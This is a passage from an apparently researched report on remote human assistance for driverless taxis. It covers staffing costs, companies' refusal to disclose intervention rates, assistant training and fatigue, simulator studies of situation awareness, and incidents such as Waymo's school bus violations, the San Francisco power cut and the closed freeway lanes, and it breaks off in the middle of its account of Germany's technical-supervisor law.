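| Cars per assistant | Example | Cost per car per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A remote driver for the whole trip | $30 |
| 3 | China's 2023 guidelines | $10 |
| 20 | Cruise in 2023, upper figure | $1.50 |
| 30 | Pony.ai's target for the end of 2025 | $1.00 |
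| 43 | Waymo's whole fleet, February 2026 | $0.70 |

Going from three cars per assistant to 20 saves $8.50 per car per hour, while going from 20 to 43 saves another 80 cents. This supports Vogt's view, also quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, that there was no "huge cost benefit" in reducing assistance much below 2–4% of driving time. Still, for a fleet with 1,600 cars on the road around the clock, 80 cents per car per hour adds up to about $11 million a year.

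Pony.ai's revenue shows why a limit of three vehicles per assistant would be hard to sustain. In Guangzhou, its newest robotaxis each brought in 299 yuan a day after discounts and refunds, according to the 2025 earnings call. Three of them earn about 900 yuan a day, which would have to cover every shift at one remote assistant's desk as well as charging, insurance, parking and repairs. Thirty earn about 9,000 yuan, so the share of revenue spent on staffing the desk would be a tenth as large.

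These sums leave out the cost of slow answers. A company that employs too few assistants will have more angry passengers and more cars standing in traffic without earning fares. Once assistance costs only a dollar or so per car per hour, keeping some spare assistants may be cheaper than dealing with blocked streets.

### The dispute over intervention rates

Outsiders could estimate the workload if companies published how often their cars receive help, but all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose this.

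Their reasons differed:

- **Waymo**, besides dismissing raw counts as immaterial, classed the figures as confidential because they would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and plans for growth.
- **May Mobility** also claimed confidentiality. It added that its rate changes continually and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so publishing the numbers could mislead people.
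- **Nuro** wrote that a detailed public answer could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information.
- **Tesla** skipped the question and referred in general terms to trade secrets.
- **Aurora** answered that the frequency "varies".
- **Motional** and **Zoox** gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for withholding it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs the figure to judge how much the vehicles still rely on humans, since companies promise to save lives by removing human error. The office found Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely and the company sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision.

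The rates are hard to compare, as May Mobility says, but a common definition would solve most of that problem. The companies already cooperate on shared definitions through AVSC.

The commercial argument has some merit, since a rival could use a request rate to estimate the quality of Waymo's software and its labour costs. But it is a stronger argument against publishing the figures than against giving them to a regulator. Waymo objected specifically to putting them in a letter that might become public without legal protection. Aurora offered the senator a private briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. Cruise published its rate in 2023, but only after a newspaper had printed a less favourable one.

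The senator's office overstates what the rate would show about safety, since a car that fails to detect its own mistakes rarely requests help. The rate would be more useful for checking whether a company has enough staff, especially if reported with the number of cars in service and the longest waits for assistance during the busiest hour.

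## Who are the remote assistants, and how well can they judge a distant street?

Most remote assistants are licensed drivers who have passed a company training course. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, which has caused a political dispute. How well they judge a street is less clear. In a German simulator study, people took about a minute to get a car past a parked vehicle, and felt less sure of the scene when they had something else to think about. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey gave an error rate for its staff.

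### Hiring and training

All seven companies require a driver's licence, although Motional has excused a few people who could not get one because of a physical disability. Otherwise, the companies' letters describe different kinds of recruit. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences. Tesla prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing. May Mobility requires experience of remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which is sensible because the job can involve judging whether a distant light is red.

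Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and live work with an instructor watching. May Mobility starts with a several-day "bootcamp", then tests trainees on policy and in simulation. Trainees who pass these tests work with real vehicles on private roads before moving to public ones.

Waymo's remote assistants must pass a separate test for each type of request they handle and recertify every six months. Its training is hard to compare with Motional's because an assistant who only checks cabins needs less preparation than one who suggests paths. Zoox gives extra training whenever its tools change or its service area grows.

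The companies also treat mistakes differently. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification at once and requires remedial training. Tesla takes people off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility counsels assistants and dismisses those whose errors are severe or persistent. Interiano wrote that Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures.

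Aurora's approach seems more likely to get near misses reported. An assistant who almost approved a bad manoeuvre may be the only person who knows about it, and instant decertification gives them a reason to keep quiet. Aurora also promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns. But none of the letters shows how many errors staff report themselves.

### Shifts and fatigue

Four companies described their working hours.

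| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks of unstated length, away from the workstation |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including 9 pm to 6 am | Assistants log out when they need a break; no fixed schedule given |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours in the daytime, just under 7 of them active | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |

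May Mobility's assistants work the shortest stretches between breaks. If Tesla's staff space their breaks evenly, they work for nearly two hours at a time. Tesla also limits them to five working days in a row.

Most fatigue rules depend on assistants admitting that they are tired. Before each shift, May Mobility's assistants fill out a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober, though a manager also assesses them. Aurora offers time off for fatigue, and Waymo's software stops sending requests to anyone who logs out. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Checks for drugs and alcohol are stricter. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its assistants every three months, an average of nearly two tests per person per year.

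Too little work can also be a problem. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) links low workload to boredom and cites the rail disaster at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where a controller was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided, killing twelve people. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility keeps phones out of reach.

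A long night shift with few requests could leave an assistant both bored and tired. Aurora could check this by comparing errors in the first and twelfth hours of a shift, but its letter does not include those figures.

### The dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. Waymo later wrote that it has two centres there and two in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, with about half of its assistants in each country. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that none of the other companies uses overseas staff.

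At the hearing, Markey argued that overseas staff might act on old information, that the arrangement created cybersecurity risks, and that Waymo was trying to replace American taxi and ride-share drivers (SFist, *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). He also warned in letters to the companies that hostile actors could seize a foreign centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in Capitol Releases). The concern is bipartisan, and Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the transport secretary to investigate (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026).

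Waymo replied that the assistants in the Philippines never drive the cars. They must hold a valid Philippine licence, have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak English at upper-intermediate level (B2 on the European scale) or better. They also learn the road rules where the cars operate. Contractors oversee them day to day under Waymo's direct supervision, whereas Tesla and Aurora employ their assistants themselves.

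Waymo reserves collisions and other emergencies for its US-based Event Response Team. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped vehicle, a reference to the 2 mph shoulder tool.

Markey's phrase "driver-like control" therefore overstates what someone who seized a Philippine centre could do, although they could still send false answers to many cars. His office's stronger objection is that an overseas centre may fall under foreign law instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Waymo's letter describes the company's technical safeguards but does not address jurisdiction.

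Waymo wrote that its investment in operations partners creates local jobs for mechanics, electricians, depot staff and others, and that these jobs far outnumber its remote assistants. This doesn't answer Markey's complaint about taxi drivers, but their jobs would be at risk wherever the assistants were based.

The senator's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because the rules of the road vary by location. Differences between American states weaken this argument. Each state has its own rules and issues its own licences, and an assistant in Michigan may be helping a car in Texas. A US licence does show some familiarity with American signs and school buses, but assistants with either kind of licence depend on Waymo's training for local rules. The office also accepts Motional's exception for disabled staff, which suggests that it sees the licence as evidence of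 knowledge that people can acquire in other ways.

Waymo measures each assistant's correctness, so it could compare error rates at its Philippine and American centres on the same types of request, but it has not published such a comparison. Without it, neither side can show whether the overseas assistants judge American streets any worse.

Politicians are already acting without such evidence. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations and promised a bill covering where assistants work and what qualifications they need. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a separate bill that would require remote assistants for driverless lorries to work in the United States, as Aurora's already do.

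### Joining a scene halfway through

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. Schrank and colleagues use Endsley's 1995 model, which divides situation awareness into three levels, each dependent on the one before.

With the robotaxi behind the double-parked lorry, the assistant at the first level perceives the lorry, the solid line and the empty cab. At the second, they understand that the lorry is parked and blocking the lane. At the third, they predict that it will stay there for several minutes and that an approaching van will pass before the robotaxi can pull out. An assistant who fails to notice the driver climbing back into the cab will also misjudge what the lorry is doing and what will happen next.

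Someone driving down the street builds up this picture gradually, while a remote assistant has to assemble it from nothing. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) cites evidence that drivers who have just taken over the controls of an automated car need additional time to perceive everything relevant, which suggests how hard this can be. Those drivers were already sitting in the car, whereas an assistant may never have seen the street. However, the assistant usually has the advantage that the car is stationary.

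Seeing a street through cameras also makes it harder to judge. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which remote observers did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects over video. Video has improved a great deal since then, so the effect is probably smaller for a modern robotaxi, but an assistant still sees only what the cameras capture.

### A German test with three street scenes

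Schrank's team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested 34 people with the engineering qualifications that German law required of a technical supervisor. They used the team's prototype workstation to help simulated vehicles with three problems. One vehicle had stopped at a puddle because it misread the reflections of buildings. Another was stuck behind a parked vehicle, and the third had reached a closed road.

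In some trials, participants also heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. This stood in for other demands on an assistant's attention, such as a help request from a second vehicle.

| Problem | What the participant had to do | Average time, no digits | Average time, harder digit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Clear the vehicle to continue | 33 s | 34 s |
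| Parked vehicle | Set waypoints through the oncoming lane | 51 s | 54 s |
| Closed road | Choose one of the suggested routes | 46 s | 54 s |

These times exclude the six to eight seconds participants took to accept the request, so the vehicle behind the parked one waited almost a minute in total. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" is much shorter, but it includes easier questions, and Waymo's staff have far more practice. The German times also include working through the screens, so they do not show how long people took to understand the street.

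Participants rated their own situation awareness at about 7.6 without a digit task and 6.0 with the harder one, on a scale from −5 to 13. Their workload score rose from about 6.5 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21. The easier digit task also raised workload but did not significantly reduce awareness.

In the study by Schrank and colleagues, participants were fastest with the easier digit task, and the harder one did not make them significantly slower than having no digit task. These results do not fully match the paper's conclusion that people took longer as the mental load increased. Everyone did the trials without digits first, so practice probably hid some of the slowing caused by mental load.

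A more basic weakness is that participants rated their own awareness. Someone who overlooked a cyclist would not know to give a lower score. Stopping the simulation and asking participants where the cyclist is would give better evidence.

Even so, the results give companies a reason not to assign other work to someone who is answering a vehicle's request. The DLR team suggests having separate staff talk with passengers. At Tesla, the same person may answer vehicles' requests and talk with passengers.

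### Screens, vibration and several vehicles at once

More information does not always help. The DLR workstation closely follows an earlier design by Kettwich and colleagues for shuttle buses. Colley and colleagues report that some people who tried the earlier version found the amount of information overwhelming. Schrank's participants gave the DLR workstation a good usability score, 76 out of 100, but they were young engineers who liked technology.

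Too little information is also a problem. Colley's team describes a Swedish project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated lorries and helped with five events. Participants wanted a view all around the lorry and could not tell when it was ready to drive itself again.

Touch-based cues are another option. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that these cues improved people's self-rated awareness compared with visual cues alone, without increasing their workload. Participants were monitoring ground and aerial vehicles for hazards, so the result is more relevant to a centre like Zoox's, where staff watch the fleet, than to one like Waymo's, where software flags problems for staff.

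Colley's roadworks experiment tested what happens when several vehicles need help at the same time. Each participant handled 30 requests, in batches of one to four. The software could present seven at once, but pilot tests had shown that four were already very demanding. The team concluded that people can handle several requests in parallel but perform worse when they do.

Waymo's assistants, by contrast, finish one request before taking another. That avoids divided attention, but each new request may come from a different street or even a different city. Colley's participants saw the same roadworks throughout, sometimes mirrored, so the experiment probably understates the effort of taking in a new scene. It also provides little evidence on whether assistants still have the last street in mind when the next one appears.

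### From the simulator to the operations centre

The exact times from these experiments are a poor basis for planning a real centre, because real assistants should be faster. Schrank's participants had 5 to 10 minutes to explore the workstation before the experimenter walked them through the tasks, while assistants at Motional train for about 60 days.

In other ways the laboratory was easier than the real job. The DLR team used only three routine scenes, which participants saw repeatedly, and the session lasted two and a half hours, far shorter than a long night shift. Colley's team deliberately left out network delay. A real assistant may also face an unfamiliar scene with a passenger waiting and traffic building up behind the car.

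The finding most likely to carry over is that extra mental work reduces awareness. The DLR team saw this even in simple, practised tasks. They expect a larger effect in difficult ones, which is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

### Approving too readily

A remote assistant can also make a mistake by trusting the vehicle too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Studies in aviation and task monitoring have found that this bias leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow its incorrect advice.

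Remote assistants seem exposed to both errors. If the robotaxi proposes to pass the lorry and the assistant sees a clear oncoming lane, they may approve without looking for the skip further along the street, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. The car's request for help ought to make the assistant cautious, but that caution may fade if the car's proposals are nearly always good. If one proposal in 1,000 were unsafe and an assistant reviewed 150 per shift, they would see an unsafe one about once every seven shifts.

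Pressure to respond quickly could make this worse, since Motional and Waymo both time their assistants. The vehicle's own safety check might also lead assistants to approve paths too quickly, since they have less reason to look closely if they expect the car to refuse a dangerous path.

The most popular method in Colley's experiment was choosing from paths the software offers, but this method also makes it easiest to accept a poor path. Drawing a path takes longer but forces the person to look at where the car will go.

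Direct measurements of automation bias in remote assistants are hard to find. The DLR study could not have detected it because the workstation suggested an appropriate action, such as giving clearance, for every request. A participant who accepted the suggestion without looking at the street would have finished sooner and made no error.

A better experiment would mix a few unsafe proposals into a long series of good ones and count how many of the unsafe ones the assistants approved. It could vary how rare the unsafe proposals were, how long people had been working and whether they had to give a reason for approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome, so researchers can't take these approval rates from aviation studies. Waymo and May Mobility, which already use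 real events in training, could run this test with their own assistants.

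## What has gone wrong when help was late, missing or mistaken?

Wrong or late remote assistance has sent a robotaxi past a school bus while children were boarding and left driverless cars blocking emergency crews. In other cases, cars drove into closed freeway lanes, apparently without detecting that they needed help. Investigators have not attributed a collision to a remote assistant's advice in any of the cases below, but several inquiries are still open.

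The table groups the failures by what went wrong with the help. The last column covers the onboard check a car makes before acting on advice.

| Failure | Main case | Could the onboard check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Not if it looks only for collisions |
| Queue overload | San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | No, because the cars had no answer to check |
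| Lost connection | Mobile network failures in the same power cut | No, for the same reason |
| Bad stopping place | Cars in the way of ambulances and fire crews | Only if it also considers whom the car is blocking |
| No request | Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | No, because it checks advice and there was none |

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires.

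NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody crashed.

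The Waymo car had behaved correctly until it received help. If nobody had answered, it would presumably have stayed where it was until the bus was ready to leave.

The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised a foreign licence and a slow connection as possible causes, but both seem less likely because the assistant was in Michigan. The image may have been unclear, or the four cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive.

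A collision check could not have caught the error, because passing the bus was illegal but the road was clear.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers earlier school bus violations, Waymo argued that its cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" as the cars drove past. But children can step out from behind a vehicle too late for any car to stop. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old in Santa Monica got out of a car and hurried across the road between two vehicles. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. No school bus was involved, but the case shows why cars need to stay stopped for school buses even when their collision avoidance works.

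A better safeguard would take account of how much harm each mistake could do. An assistant who wrongly answers "no" may let the car drive past children, while a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait a little longer than necessary. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm every "no", though two people looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake.

### The same violation without a remote assistant

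Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, close to students who were getting off.

In its recall report, Waymo attributed the problem to a software release from August 2025. A feature makes the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so the software could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus and should drive on. Waymo counted 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December.

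The recall report describes no remote advice; the software made this mistake by itself. In Austin two months later, the car stopped and drove on only after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The November correction may have worked in Austin, but it did not cover mistakes by remote assistants.

The violations continued after the correction. NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March 2026, again in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the correction.

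Austin's schools have recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's have recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation.

It is unclear how many of the 25 violations involved a remote assistant. NTSB's final report may settle this for the Austin cases, but Koopman expects it to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Until then, there is no official finding on why the assistant answered "No", or on whether Waymo has since changed the question or the assistant's screen.

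### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would ask a remote assistant to confirm that crossing was safe and appropriate, then wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services:

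- **Noon:** The first traffic lights were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo began returning cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo stopped offering rides and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.
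- **The next day:** Service resumed, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, or about 1.9 per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to collect it. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

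SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing in March 2026, gives a harsher account. At least 63 cars needed manual retrieval, and at least three hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

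Emergency staff trying to clear the streets then had trouble reaching the company. The city's emergency director told the hearing that her department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars that had left them stopped.

At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company's representative told the commission that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", and cited trade secrets when officials pressed for figures. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later.

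### Why the queue grew

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's timeline mostly supports him. Traffic lights had been failing for five hours before the requests surged, and the company kept offering rides for almost an hour after that.

The software contributed by making the cars wait for permission to cross dark signals, which they could usually do alone. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company explained that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet.

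Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises two other possibilities. Companies may sort and assign requests badly, making delays grow faster than they would from the staff shortage alone. Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. A queue that treats each car separately could send help first to a car that another one is still blocking.

Waymo has since changed both its operations centre and its cars. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so the cars have more context and request fewer confirmations. The company told the city hearing that it had increased training for hotline staff and created a system for prioritising urgent problems.

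Fewer confirmations should mean shorter queues, but also fewer chances for a person to notice something unusual. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026 because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals. Nothing suggests that the blackout changes caused this problem, but a confirmation could be worth the wait at an intersection where the lights are out and a police officer is present.

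### Lost connections

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith speculated soon afterwards that the cars might have been unable to reach their remote assistants.

In both of its accounts, Waymo attributes the stops to the backlog and does not mention lost connections. The company was able to direct its fleet to pull over and park, so many cars must still have been connected. Some may have lost their connection temporarily, but without connection records, nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the 1,593 stops this explains.

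A longer network failure would be harder to manage than a long queue for remote assistance. The company could not alert cars it cannot reach that an area had lost power, and adding staff would not help. The cars would have to cross intersections with dead traffic lights or find somewhere to park by themselves. Emergency workers might also be unable to phone for help. Axios raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets after an earthquake, flood or fire.

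### Stopping in the wrong place

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. Once a battery is flat, a remote assistant can only send someone to fetch the car. Help would have been useful earlier, while the cars still had enough charge to leave the queue or park.

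Emergency crews often have to deal with such cars themselves. A robotaxi blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting, and a CNN investigation found other disruptions to emergency responses, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo and San Francisco officials agree that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

An onboard check that looks only for collisions will not flag a stationary car. To reduce obstruction, the software would also have to account for who needs the space, for example by detecting a siren and leaving room before the street fills up. Even then, a car with traffic in front and behind may have nowhere to go.

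Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. On 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. This took only seconds, so a remote assistant who first learned of the crash as the car began to pull over would have had almost no time to understand the scene and intervene. A rule that kept the car still until someone had checked around and beneath it would have let remote staff help.

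The response to the Santa Monica collision followed a safer order, since the Waymo car pulled over only after the girl had walked to the kerb and a remote assistant had called 911. The car blocked a lane for a time, but that mattered less than making sure nobody was in danger when it moved.

### Cars that did not recognise the problem

Waymo's cars probably entered closed freeway lanes without requesting help, although the public reports do not settle this.

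The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

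In the second case, a car might have detected the cones but wrongly calculated that driving between them was the better option. Nothing would then have prompted a request for help, because the software had already selected an action.

Cars that share software can also repeat each other's mistakes. If the seven cars reached the cones a few minutes apart, an alert from the first could have let remote staff close the area to the other six. The recall report does not give their arrival times, so it is unclear whether staff had that chance.

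Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on the 25th of that month. The remedy included better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds inside them and more ways for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The three cars on 9 November entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on a freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so workers can clear the road ahead.

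California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. More remote assistance had not been enough, because a car at freeway speed can reach the workers before anyone in an operations centre has looked at the picture.

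On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The report does not mention a request for help. Since the software had detected the danger, it seems that stopping to ask for help would have worked. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely.

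Flooding in San Francisco that November led to the opposite problem, with several Waymo cars stalling in traffic (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Stopping for deep water is sensible, but the cars still needed to get out of traffic.

### Does safety depend on remote staff?

All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles can drive safely without remote assistance. The best argument for this claim is that a driverless car can always stop. It brakes for pedestrians by itself, can reject advice that would lead to a collision, and can wait if no remote assistant answers.

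The cases above mostly support the companies on collisions that are seconds away, because none of the cars was waiting for a person to tell it to brake. The school bus case, the power cut and the closed freeway lanes caused no reported collisions with people. Markey (2026) himself wrote to NHTSA that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

The claim is much weaker over a longer period, because someone has to move a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance, and help came too slowly during the power cut. Smith says a car that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. He therefore wants SAE International's standard to set minimum requirements for a safe stop.

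The school bus case is a more direct counterexample. The car was safe while it waited, and a remote assistant's answer made it less safe. Safety therefore depends on remote staff at least in that they can reduce it.

Waymo also treats remote assistance as part of safety in its own documents. After the power cut, the company wrote that a car may request confirmation "to ensure it makes the safest choice". Its remedy for a safety defect on freeways included more remote assistance. Both are hard to reconcile with the idea that remote staff only keep the service running.

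A driverless car should not need a remote assistant to avoid an imminent collision, but it may still need one to interpret a police officer's instructions, get out of an ambulance's way or decide whether a flooded road is passable. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees the power cut as evidence that remote assistance has limits and needs regulation.

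### What the incidents cannot show without rates

These cases prove that each kind of failure can happen, except for the lost connection, where the evidence is thin. They do not show how often the failures happen. For example, the public knows of one wrong answer that Waymo's assistants gave about a school bus, but not how many such questions they answered correctly last year. One error in 100 answers would be a serious problem for the company, while one in 100,000 would be a much better record.

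A fair comparison also needs figures for human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report does not include the numbers.

The data on the power cut are also incomplete. Waymo published the number of stops, 1,593, but not the number on an ordinary Saturday, so the increase is unknown. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. At the city hearing, the company would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet. It reports stoppages to the state every quarter but claims confidentiality for those figures.

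Even complete stoppage figures would not measure dependence on remote staff exactly. Waymo told the commission that it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed help unless an expert reviews the event. Reviewing a random sample would be enough for a good estimate.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they tend to be ones that people outside the company could see. The bus in Austin had cameras to record drivers who ignored its stop arms, and the stalled cars in San Francisco were in public view. A remote assistant's wrong answer about a few cones in an empty street would probably go unnoticed outside the company. Nearly all the recent cases involve Waymo, but its fleet is so large that the lack of similar reports about smaller companies is weak evidence that their remote assistance works better.

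## What does German law require of the technical supervisor?

German law requires a qualified technical supervisor to be ready to respond whenever a driverless vehicle is in regular service on public roads. The supervisor can switch off the driving function and approve exceptional manoeuvres, but does not have to watch the vehicle. One supervisor may cover several vehicles, and the law sets no maximum. The entry requirements are much stricter than those of the American companies and include an engineering degree or a technician's certificate.

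The rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, or StVG), which parliament added in 2021. The details are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV. The government explained its reasons in a memorandum attached to its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Parliament's transport committee then amended several passages of the bill, and the changes appear in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021).

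### A condition of approval

A driverless vehicle needs three approvals before it can enter service. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants the manufacturer an operating permit for the vehicle. A state authority, or a federal road company on federally administered trunk roads, approves the area where the keeper wants to run it. The keeper then registers the vehicle.

To have an operating area approved, the keeper must declare that a qualified supervisor and suitable equipment are in place, and must prove that deactivation and the release of manoeuvres are possible "at all times" in that area. Under section 10 of the ordinance, the authority must revoke the approval if it learns that the keeper can no longer guarantee this during operation.

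A keeper who is an individual can act as supervisor if qualified. A company must appoint someone, because only a natural person can be the supervisor. In either case, the keeper must provide the rooms and computer systems the supervisor needs.

### Passing the lorry under German law

The Act prescribes the exchange between vehicle and supervisor. For the robotaxi behind the double-parked lorry, it works like this:

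1. **The robotaxi stops.** It could continue only by crossing the solid line, which would break a traffic rule. It must therefore put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. **It proposes a way forward.** The robotaxi suggests passing the lorry through the oncoming lane, and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation.
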